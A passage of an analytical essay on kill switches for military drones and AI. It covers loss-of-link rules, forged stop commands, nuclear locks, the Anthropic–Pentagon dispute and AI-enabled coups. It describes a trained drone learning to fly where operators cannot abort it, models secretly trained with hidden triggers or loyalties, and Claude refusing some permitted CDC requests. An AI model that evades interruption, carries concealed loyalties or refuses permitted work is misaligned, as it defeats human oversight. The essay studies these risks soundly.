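A milder version of the problem could arise even if the program does no planning. Suppose developers train a drone's navigation program by trial and error in a simulator and reward it for hits. On 100 flights over open ground, simulated operators abort 20 and the drone scores 72 hits. On 100 flights behind a ridge, the abort order never gets through and the drone scores 85. Training will favour the ridge, and the finished program will tend to fly where nobody can stop it, although it has no concept of an operator. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) proved that some standard learning methods don't develop this bias, and that others avoid it after a small change. Developers can also check for the bias by comparing how often the drone loses contact before and after training.

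Keeping the stop control outside the learned software also helps here, because a program can't learn to change a circuit it can't access. It might still cut the link that carries the stop order, as the drone in Hamilton's story did by destroying the tower. A loss-of-link rule that ends the attack whenever contact fails would remove the benefit of cutting the link, since the drone would score nothing after the tower fell, but it would also let an enemy end the attack with a jammer.

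## What happens when an enemy jams the link or triggers the switch?

When an enemy jams a weapon's link, the result depends on the loss-of-link rule its owner chose. If the weapon stops, the jammer has disabled it and can do the same to the next one at almost no extra cost. If the weapon carries on, the jammer achieves little, but the owner can no longer call off the attack when a bus pulls up beside the target. Encryption doesn't prevent jamming, because a jammer can drown out a signal without decoding it.

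### Carry on or stop?

In a simple model, whether a weapon should carry on after losing its link depends on the value *V* of completing a lawful attack, the harm *H* done by an attack that the owner should have called off, and the chance *q* that a given attack should have been called off. Stopping has a value of zero. Carrying on has an average value of (1 − *q*)*V* − *qH*, so it is better than stopping only if *q* is below *V*/(*V* + *H*).

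Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong attack does 20 times as much harm as a lawful one does good, so *V* = 1 and *H* = 20. The limit is then 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. Carrying on gains 0.79 per weapon if 1 percent of attacks deserve a recall, but loses 1.1 if 10 percent do. An owner who puts the harm at 100 times the good should make the weapon stop whenever *q* is above about 1 percent.

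After the link fails, *q* grows because nobody is checking the scene. If an arrival is the only reason to call off the attack, then in the field that one person crosses every ten hours on average, *q* passes 4.8 percent about 29 minutes after the last check. On a street where someone passes every minute, it takes about three seconds. In general, the time limit is ln(1 + *V*/*H*)/*r*, where *r* is the rate at which people arrive. A sensible rule could therefore let the weapon carry on for a while and then stop.

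The model leaves out several important things, including that losing the link is evidence about the target. Armies put jammers near things worth protecting, so a jammed drone may well be close to a lawful target. But jamming often disrupts satellite navigation too, and a drone that has strayed is more likely to attack the wrong thing. An owner should estimate *q* from flights that were jammed, since an estimate from flights without jamming could be far too low.

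Making drones stop when they lose contact also gives the enemy more reason to jam them. Suppose the enemy jams 30 of every 100 drones, mainly to spoil their navigation, while they can carry on without contact. If the owner then makes them stop, each jammer becomes much more useful, and the enemy may buy enough to jam 80. A planner who relied on the old figure would expect to lose 30 drones but would lose 80.

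*V* and *H* also affect different people. The army gains from a lawful strike, while the people living near the target suffer most of the harm from a wrong one. An army that sets both numbers itself has a reason to choose a low *H*, because a low *H* makes carrying on look better.

Links also fail without enemy action. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months on a Ukrainian attack-drone team whose pilots sat up to 10 kilometres from their targets. When terrain blocked the signal near the ground, pilots sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped its momentum would carry it there after they lost control. A rule that stopped a weapon as soon as it lost its link would cancel many attacks like these in their last seconds, after a person had already chosen the target.

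### Forged stop commands

A weapon that accepts a stop command from its owner may also accept one from an enemy who can imitate the owner. Let *s* be the chance that the enemy can trigger the switch and *d* the chance that the owner's command arrives in time. The switch then prevents *q* × *d* × *H* of harm from wrong attacks and loses *s* × (1 − *q*) × *V* when the enemy stops lawful ones. It is worth having if the harm prevented is larger than the value lost.

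Suppose an army launches 10,000 weapons, with *q* at 1 percent, *d* at one half and the same *V* and *H* as before. A hundred weapons head for something they shouldn't hit. The owner stops 50 of them in time, which is worth as much as 1,000 lawful attacks. If the enemy can stop 10 percent of the weapons, it prevents 990 lawful attacks, so the switch does slightly more good than harm. The enemy would also halt a few wrong attacks that the owner had missed. Counting those, the switch breaks even when the enemy can stop about 11 percent of the weapons, rather than about 10.

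Better targeting makes the switch harder to justify. If only one attack in 1,000 should be recalled, the switch does more harm than good once *s* exceeds about 1 percent. Jamming has a similar effect because it delays the owner's commands. With *q* back at 1 percent but only a tenth of commands arriving in time, that threshold is about 2 percent. The enemy gains by blocking a recall if the weapon has mistaken its owner's troops for a target. But a jammer drowns out every message on its frequency, including recalls that would spare the enemy's own civilians, which the enemy has no reason to block.

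The averages are misleading when every weapon accepts the same key. Suppose *s* is 5 percent, well below the original break-even. If the enemy has to defeat each weapon separately, it stops about 50 in every 1,000, and the chance that it stops more than 100 is negligible. If one stolen key works on all of them, the enemy has a 5 percent chance of stopping all 1,000. The average loss is 50 in both cases, but an army that can easily replace 50 drones may lose a battle if all 1,000 stop at once.

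An enemy who steals a key can also choose when to use it. Copying a key need not leave any trace in the weapons, so the enemy can wait until the day of an offensive, when each lawful attack may be worth ten times as much as usual. At that value, the break-even point falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. Until the enemy uses the key, the owner sees a switch that has never misfired and has good reason to build more weapons that depend on it.

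Forged commands have already brought drones down. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, an officer with the call sign Secret describes how his Ukrainian unit imitated the operators of Russian drones. For a time, the unit could order a drone to reconnect. The drone then disconnected from its real operator, failed to find another and fell to the ground. Any command that disconnects a weapon from its operator can thus serve as a kill switch, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

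Secret also says that when Russian engineers change the programming or hardware of a type of drone, his unit can lose overnight the ability to bring it down. So *s* may be high across a whole fleet for weeks, then drop to almost nothing once the owner notices the losses and issues an update.

### How many drones jamming stops

Figures for Ukraine are incomplete and measure different things. In May 2023, RUSI's *Meatgrinder* put Ukrainian drone losses at about 10,000 a month. It also reported that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front, used mainly against drones. Some of the 10,000 drones must have crashed or been shot down, so the figure is an upper limit on losses to jamming.

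In Jajcay's statistics from a deployment in 2024 and 2025, 43 percent of his team's sorties hit their targets and enemy jamming brought down 31 percent, which is more than half of the failures. These figures exclude missions that the team refused to fly because of interference, bad weather or faults. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 percent. But commanders sometimes insisted on flying into jamming that the team knew about, which increased the losses. The results come from one team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting.

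About another 3 percent of the sorties failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning. Infantry with portable jammers often switched them on when they heard a drone, without checking whose it was. A weapon that stops when it loses contact would therefore stop when its own side jammed it, as well as when the enemy did.

Russia has also lost many drones to jamming. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* reports an assessment of long-range attack drones in October and November 2024 by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The count includes decoys, so it doesn't show that jamming saved 45 percent of the targets. Most of these drones followed preset routes without a pilot, and the jammers mainly disrupted their satellite navigation.

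At short range, both armies have since moved to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, a link that is harder to jam. *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* (Axe, 2026) reports that most of Russia's small attack drones used one by August 2026. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, puts their range at over 30 kilometres.

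Within that range, a cable removes much of the dilemma, and an enemy who wanted to forge a command would first have to reach the cable. But the cable can snag or break, so the weapon still needs a rule for what to do when it loses the link. Jajcay adds that a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one and couldn't circle a target or double back without risking a tangle. So an operator who calls off a dive may have trouble sending the drone round again.

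Heavier Russian drones that fly too far for a cable mostly relay their signals by mesh radio. By contrast, Semafor reported in June 2026 that AI-guided drones in Ukraine could increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cut off their operators.

A shared network, like a shared key, is a single point of failure. An army can protect the radio on every drone and still lose contact with all of them at once if they depend on one service. In October 2026, Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reported that trouble with Starlink, a satellite internet service, was threatening Ukraine's recent gains against Russia's jet-powered drones.

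### The American drone that came down in Iran

In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone, on state television. It had come down near Kashmar, about 140 miles inside the country. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* carried the most detailed explanation, from an anonymous engineer who said he was working on the captured aircraft. By his account, Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot, then fed it false satellite-navigation signals so that it landed in Iran as if it had reached its base in Afghanistan. He said a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two places had damaged its underside.

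American officials rejected this, and one told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". General Norton Schwartz, then head of the US Air Force, said the Air Force knew the cause but would not release it, and was certain that Iran was not involved, according to SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn’t Down Captured Drone*.

Independent experts were mostly sceptical too. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, they said Iran would have had to find a stealth aircraft at perhaps 40,000 feet, jam an encrypted navigation signal and replace it with a false one that the drone accepted. Most thought the drone had more likely failed and glided to a rough landing. Iran replied that a rough landing would have done more damage, but it had hidden the landing gear, where such damage would show, behind banners. Some engineers also object that the RQ-170 steers mainly by inertial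 navigation, which measures the aircraft's own movements and needs no satellites.

The Iranian account rests on one anonymous source, and the American account rests on a cause that the government has not made public. A malfunction seems more likely, but the evidence doesn't exclude a hijacking. The drone was programmed to fly home if it lost its link, so if the engineer was right, Iran only had to cut the link and then misdirect it. Iran did not need to forge an order to land.

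The Ukrainian officer Secret describes a simpler way to exploit such a rule. When jammed, some Russian drones turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. His unit then switches the jammer off, and the drone comes forward again. By repeating this, the unit can keep the drone in one place until it runs out of fuel. Engineers could program the drone to return home after the second interruption, but then two short bursts of jamming would end its mission.

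### Always and never

Nuclear weapons present the same conflict in an extreme form. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that an American nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never detonate otherwise. People in the field call this the always/never problem.

The requirement limits the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation before anyone sends the signals that prepare a weapon to fire. That chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. For the "always" side, Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* explains that the armed forces measure the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step it requires.

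A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist whose Columbia University page collects the public record on these locks, traces them to an inspection of American weapons at allied bases in Europe. Foreign pilots sat in aircraft loaded with the weapons, ready to take off, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. At a German airfield, an inspector asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot decided to leave without permission. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the inspection team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

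The American armed forces resisted the locks for years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. The armed forces eventually accepted the locks, partly because the locks let them spread weapons over many sites in a crisis, making the weapons harder for an enemy to destroy, without giving up control over their use.

Even so, in 1974 the secretary of defense learned that many smaller nuclear weapons in Europe still had no such lock, just as two NATO allies had started fighting each other. Bellovin also repeats the claim that the unlock code at U.S. missile silos was eight zeros. The Air Force has told Congress that nobody ever used such a code to enable a missile, but it did not thereby deny that the locks were set to that code. If the claim is true, crews had made the locks useless because they feared a delay more than a theft.

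The Navy left permissive action links off its weapons at sea because an enemy was unlikely to capture them, no foreign troops had custody, and a submarine might not receive the code. Launching a submarine's missiles instead required several keys and most of the crew, although the Navy later added a coded control. The United States therefore relied on the crew where communications were least reliable. An autonomous drone can't use this safeguard because it has no crew.

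### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A permissive action link is a lock that someone must open before a weapon can work, while a kill switch stops a weapon that is already working. If no signal arrives, a nuclear weapon stays locked, but a drone carries on unless its owner has programmed it to respond to the loss of signal. The United States can tolerate locks that stay shut because it spends heavily on making sure that real orders get through. The nuclear missiles it keeps on alert cannot be recalled after launch. Nuclear practice is therefore a good model for authorising an attack but offers almost no guidance on calling one back.

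The lock checks that whoever orders an attack has the authority to do so. But an autonomous weapon typically fails after an authorised launch, when its software targets a tractor, or a tank with civilians beside it, and no authorisation code can detect that.

Nuclear weapons are also few and closely guarded. The Department of Defense screens everyone who works with them, and no one may be alone with a weapon. The attack drones in Jajcay's unit cost about $500 per sortie and came from many small workshops. A full quarter could not take off because of a fault, often in the radio receiver or video transmitter. An army could not assign two guards to each of these drones. A lock built to the same standard as the rest of the drone would sometimes fail to open.

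Enemies also routinely capture cheap drones. If all the drones share a secret key, and each captured drone has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it, an enemy that captures 1,000 drones has a 63 percent chance of getting the key. By contrast, the capture of even one nuclear weapon would be an emergency, and its lock only has to hold until the owner recovers or destroys the weapon.

Some nuclear locks permanently disable the bomb after too many wrong codes. This works well if a thief has the bomb, because the owner wants it disabled. On a drone in flight, the same feature would let an enemy disable the weapon by sending wrong codes. If the drone instead stopped accepting codes after too many wrong ones, the enemy could block the owner's override in the same way.

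The model above shows why the nuclear case is easier to settle in principle. If an unauthorised detonation is a million times worse than a failure to fire, the limit on *q* is about one in a million, and a weapon should stay locked when there is doubt. With conventional weapons, *V* and *H* are close enough that the answer can change from one attack to the next. Even for nuclear weapons, the trade-off returns once fighting starts. An article in War on the Rocks argues that no command system can combine the flexibility needed in a war with the tight control needed to prevent unauthorised launches.

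### What the remedies cost

The most basic protection against forged orders is authentication. The owner's transmitter adds a short code, calculated from the message and a secret key, and the weapon ignores any message whose code doesn't match. Each message also carries a number or a time, so an enemy can't record a real stop order and resend it later. The calculation needs very little computing power. Handling the keys takes more effort, because an operator with the wrong key can't stop the weapon either.

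Armies have often skipped such protections. In 2009, militants in Iraq used cheap off-the-shelf software to download unencrypted live video from American Predator drones, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Jajcay's team flew on unencrypted analogue radio. Encryption isn't always enough. In 2023 RUSI reported that Russia was apparently decrypting Ukrainian radios with 256-bit keys in real time. Nobody is known to be able to break a well-made cipher of that strength by guessing, so if the report is right, Russia more likely captured radios or took advantage of careless handling of keys. In the model, authentication can make *s* small, but it doesn't prevent jamming.

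Giving each weapon its own key limits what an enemy learns from a captured one, but it slows the owner down when the whole fleet has to be stopped, for instance after the discovery of a flaw in the targeting software that every weapon shares. If a transmitter needs a tenth of a second for each message, 1,000 stop orders take 100 seconds, and longer if it repeats them. Some permissive action links accept several keys, so that one transmission can unlock a chosen group. If each group of 50 weapons shared a stop key in the same way, the owner could stop the fleet with 20 messages, but an enemy who stole a group key could stop 50 weapons.

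Digital signatures avoid storing a secret in the weapon. The owner signs orders with a private key, and the weapon holds a matching public key that can check a signature but can't produce one. An enemy could take apart any number of captured drones without learning how to forge an order. The owner's private key would still control every weapon, so it would need to be guarded like nuclear codes. Guarding one key is far easier than guarding 10,000 drones, although the people who hold it may take longer to reach in an emergency.

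Short missions reduce the need for a link, but they also shorten the drone's range. In the field example, a drone that could otherwise search for an hour would cover roughly half as much ground under the 29-minute limit. Such a limit also rules out long-range attacks on moving targets unless another aircraft checks the area shortly before the drone arrives.

Timers and boundaries keep working when the link is down, and jamming the link can't trigger them. But false navigation signals can defeat a boundary, and an enemy that reads the timer setting in a captured drone knows how long to keep its tanks under cover.

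An owner can also set different rules for different targets. The table applies the model to four invented cases.

| Situation when the link fails | *V* | *H* | Limit on *q* | Assumed *q* | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor flying at a missile that is about to hit a ship | 50 | 100 | 33% | 2% | Carry on |
| Drone diving on a tank that a person has chosen | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | 0.5% | Carry on |
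| Drone searching an empty field for tanks | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | 1%, rising with time | Carry on, then stop |
| Drone searching a town for trucks | 1 | 50 | 2% | 10% | Stop |

The second case suggests a useful compromise: a weapon that loses contact may finish an attack on a target that a person has confirmed, but may not choose a new one. Suppose 100 drones lose their links, 70 of them after a person has confirmed the target and 30 before, and that *q* is 0.5 percent for the confirmed targets and 10 percent for the rest, with *V* = 1 and *H* = 20. If all 100 carry on, the result is worth about 30 lawful attacks. If only the 70 with confirmed targets carry on, it is worth about 63, because the other 30 would have done more harm than good. The compromise fails where jamming covers such a wide area that nobody can confirm a target before the link is lost. It also requires software that can tell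 whether the tank it sees after smoke has blocked its view is the one the person confirmed.

An enemy can exploit rules that differ from place to place. If drones stop over towns when they lose contact, an enemy who learns this can park its trucks in a town and put a jammer beside them. The law of war forbids using civilians as a shield, but armies do it anyway. The drones' owner would then have to leave the trucks alone or attack them with a weapon that keeps its link, such as a drone on a cable.

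## Who should hold the switch, and does it prevent misuse?

People also propose kill switches to prevent the misuse of weapons that work properly. An enemy may steal or capture the weapons, or a buyer may pass them on to a group that attacks civilians. A government may order its own forces to use them unlawfully, and whoever controls them may use them to seize power.

A switch helps prevent misuse only if someone other than the misuser holds it and is willing to use it. That person may also abuse the power it gives them.

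| Misuse | Who would have to hold the switch | What else the holder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or capture | The owner | Very little that the owner couldn't do already |
| Resale to a group that attacks civilians | The maker or the maker's government | Disarm a buyer in the middle of a war |
| Unlawful orders from the owner's government | A court, a legislature or software in the weapon | Block lawful orders |
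| Seizure of power | Several bodies that the plotters don't control | Leave the country undefended |

### Stolen and resold weapons

Remote locks can work against thieves. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, and some of it ended up in Chechnya. CNN reported that the combine harvesters wouldn't start there because someone had locked them remotely. The thieves could still sell the parts, and according to CNN's source they had found consultants to try to bypass the lock.

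A thief can defeat a remote shutdown command by keeping the weapon away from radio signals. An expiring licence works without a signal. If a drone needs a new code from its owner every 30 days to keep working, a thief who takes it at a random point in that period can use it for 15 days on average. But a besieged unit that can't get new codes also loses the use of its own drones. An enemy with a good workshop can also replace the computer, so the licence mainly delays misuse.

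An owner's switch is no use if the owner no longer exists. By the Pentagon's estimate, about $7 billion worth of equipment that the United States had given Afghan forces was still in the country when the Afghan government fell in August 2021. Only the United States, as the supplier, could then have switched any of it off.

Stopping weapons that have been resold also requires the supplier to hold the switch, because the owner is the one who breaks the rules. In 2019 CNN reported that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had passed American-made weapons to militias in Yemen, including fighters linked to al-Qaeda, in breach of their agreements with Washington. A supplier with a switch would first have to learn where the weapons were. If the weapons transmitted their positions, the supplier could also follow every operation the buyer carried out. A government that values the buyer as an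 ally may prefer not to use the switch.

### Should a company be able to switch off an army's AI?

In June 2026 President Trump ruled out such a switch for companies that supply AI to American forces. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system they depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear from this wording whether the government could also approve disabling a system, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum suggests that it could.

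The memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements, according to its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

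The case for this rule is strong. Voters can't remove the head of a company, and an army can't plan an operation around software that its supplier might withdraw halfway through. An enemy who breaks into the company's systems could also use a switch held there.

But the rule guards only against the government's suppliers, so it doesn't protect anyone from the government itself. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor them and correct what they do, so the government keeps its own means of stopping them. It also requires AI to operate within the law and makes commanders accountable for civil liberties. EPIC, an American privacy group, dismisses these assurances as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum also orders a revision of the Pentagon's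 directive on autonomous weapons.

Agencies may enforce the rule "through contractual clauses or other means". A clause makes it a breach of contract for a company to disable its software, but the company may still be able to do it. To remove that ability, the government has to run the software on computers it controls and decide when to install new versions.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

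Three months before the memorandum, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account. The Pentagon had used a government version of Claude since March 2025 under a usage policy that prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In the autumn of 2025 it told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered that wording similar to "all lawful uses" be added to every Pentagon contract for AI services.

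Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

That argument about reliability is consistent with the evidence that classifiers often fail in unfamiliar conditions, although Claude is a general language model and not a drone's image classifier. The argument would no longer apply if the models became reliable. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", an objection that better test results wouldn't remove.

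Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would have a veto over his department. On this view, the law sets the limits and elected leaders decide what to do within them. If every supplier added its own prohibitions, a commander would have to remember which program allowed which attack. The weakness of "all lawful uses" is that American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so the phrase settled the dispute about them entirely in the Pentagon's favour.

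The two sides also disagree about how the limits would have worked. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. There would be no time for such a call with a missile half a minute away. The judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

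On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, under which the government might compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later noted that the first threat treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

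### A contract, a built-in refusal and a switch

Michael's memorandum in support of the designation warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic had no switch that would let it do so. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence in court that the company can't "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, or see what the Pentagon asks it. Deployed models don't change by themselves, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before anyone uses it in operations.

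The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If the Pentagon had put Claude in an autonomous weapon in breach of the policy, the weapon would have kept working, and Anthropic might not have known. The company could have gone to court or declined to renew the contract, but neither would have stopped an attack.

A refusal built into the model differs from both a contract and a switch because developers train the model to decline certain requests, and it then does so without a communications link or any action by the company. In 2025 the CDC, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests without anyone pressing a switch. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

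By the summer the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door. It still worried that the company might secretly train unwanted behaviour into a future model. Tests can't fully exclude that, because a saboteur would choose a trigger that testers were unlikely to try. But this problem applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

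### Where the lawsuits stand

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair procedure, and had no reasonable basis for calling it a supply-chain risk. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

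On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

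As a result, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies can still use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The court had not yet announced a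 decision.

Both sides have cited AI's unpredictability. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Katsas said it might not work as the government wants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei gave much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. If unpredictability is a reason to distrust a supplier, it is at least as good a reason not to let the supplier's model choose targets.

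Under the appeals court's reasoning, a weapon maker that trained a drone's software, without the Pentagon's agreement, to refuse unlawful orders might face the same designation, even if its motives were good. The ruling does not prevent the Pentagon from asking for software that does this.

### Allies and satellite links

A supplier's government can have the same hold over a buyer as a company can. In March 2025 the United States briefly suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. Europeans then asked whether Washington could also switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold them. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence electronics company, told the newspaper *Bild* that the kill switch was more than a rumour, though he thought the United States could ground the aircraft more easily through the system that plans their missions. The Pentagon's F-35 office and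 the Swiss defence ministry denied that any kill switch existed. Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication of one and that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft.

Nobody has published evidence of a hidden switch, and the denials may well be true. But the United States could disable foreign F-35s over time without one, because they depend on American spare parts, software updates and data files that help their sensors recognise enemy radars. To use an invented figure, if each month without parts grounded a tenth of the aircraft still flying, half the fleet would be out of use after six or seven months.

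Withholding support can weaken a buyer in a long war, but it leaves the buyer time to negotiate or look for parts elsewhere. It is too slow to stop an unlawful strike planned for the next day or a coup that ends within hours. An instant switch could stop either, but it would also give the buyer no time to respond if the supplier's government changed its mind about the war.

A company can disable a weapon it neither made nor sold if the weapon relies on its service. Ukraine's armed forces have depended heavily on Starlink, which is run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, since 2022. That year, Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives lost their connection as they approached the Russian fleet in Crimea. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused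 an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it, and Isaacson accepted the correction.

Reuters reported a more direct case in 2025. Three people familiar with the order said that in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk told an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson. At least 100 terminals lost service. Ukrainian troops lost communications, surveillance drones lost contact, and artillery units had trouble aiming. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate.

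Musk reportedly feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a Russian nuclear attack. Even if that fear was reasonable, he could make the decision alone, and Ukraine had nobody to appeal to. Memorandum 11 might not cover a similar case involving American forces. It says companies must not be able to prevent the use of "an AI system". A satellite link isn't an AI system, although cutting it can stop one that relies on it.

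The same control over the network later helped Ukraine. Russian troops had obtained Starlink terminals through middlemen, and in February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government restricted service in Ukraine to terminals on an approved list. Many Russian units lost their connections. The supplier could disable equipment in the wrong hands partly because the terminals are useless without the network. A drone that navigates and selects targets on board does not depend on a network in this way.

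### Soldiers can refuse

A switch held by a government does not protect its people when it turns its forces on them, but soldiers may refuse to fire. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take power in Moscow and wanted Alpha, a KGB commando unit, to storm the Russian parliament. Alpha's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

A soldier's refusal doesn't always stop an order from being carried out. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced and imprisoned him, and the army went in without him. Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse plainly criminal orders, but many have obeyed them. A soldier who refuses may also go to prison if a court later rules that the order was lawful.

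Refusal works as a check because a ruler needs many people to obey, and they may decide differently. Suppose a ruler needs at least eight of ten army units, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of obeying. The chance that enough units obey is about 5 percent. If the ten units were robots running the same program, all ten would obey or all ten would refuse. Human units' decisions are not independent either, since units watch one another, but they vary far more than the decisions of robots running the same program.

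Remote control preserves some of this check, because each pilot can refuse an order. The check gets weaker as one person controls more machines, and it nearly disappears if one officer can launch hundreds of drones that choose their own targets. Technicians still have to charge the batteries and load the warheads, and they can refuse too, but they may not know what a flight is for. An army that expects refusals can also prepare the drones weeks in advance.

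### How AI could make coups easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this worry into a general argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Nobody has ever seized or held power alone, because doing so has required soldiers to fight and officials to run the state. If AI could do that work, a small group that controlled the AI would no longer need their cooperation. The report identifies three ways this could happen.

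One form of misuse is open loyalty. A head of state could insist that military AI obey him personally rather than the law, and could justify this by citing the need for clear command. Another is secret loyalty. Someone at an AI company, or an intruder, could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. If engineers then used that model to build its successors, the loyalty might spread to military systems that nobody had tampered with directly. The last is exclusive access, where a few people control much more capable AI than anyone else and use it to plan a coup or develop new weapons.

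Coup plotters would not need to control every robot. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed in barracks, so corrupting one type of drone might be enough if other forces hesitated.

The argument depends on AI that is far more capable than anything now inside a weapon. A drone with an image classifier can kill protesters, but it can't collect taxes or run a ministry. No such coup has taken place, so the argument rests on history and reasoning about incentives. Plotters might also meet resistance from human soldiers and machines from other suppliers. But the part about soldiers' refusal needs much less advanced technology, because a ruler who lacks only men willing to shoot could already use armed drones in place of some of them.

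A single master switch could make a coup easier. A president who held it could disable the units that opposed him, and a general could do the same to units loyal to the president. A company head with a secret switch could leave the whole country defenceless. Memorandum 11 addresses the danger from companies. It relies on the law, and on commanders and others willing to enforce the law, to stop a leader who misuses the forces under his own command.

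### Should a robot refuse unlawful orders?

If robots replace soldiers who might have refused illegal orders, engineers could try to make the robots refuse them too. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that designers should make AI agents refuse to break important laws even when their users order them to, and that this matters most for AI working for governments. Otherwise, they warn, officials could acquire "AI henchmen" that obey any order and that no court can punish. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want military AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups.

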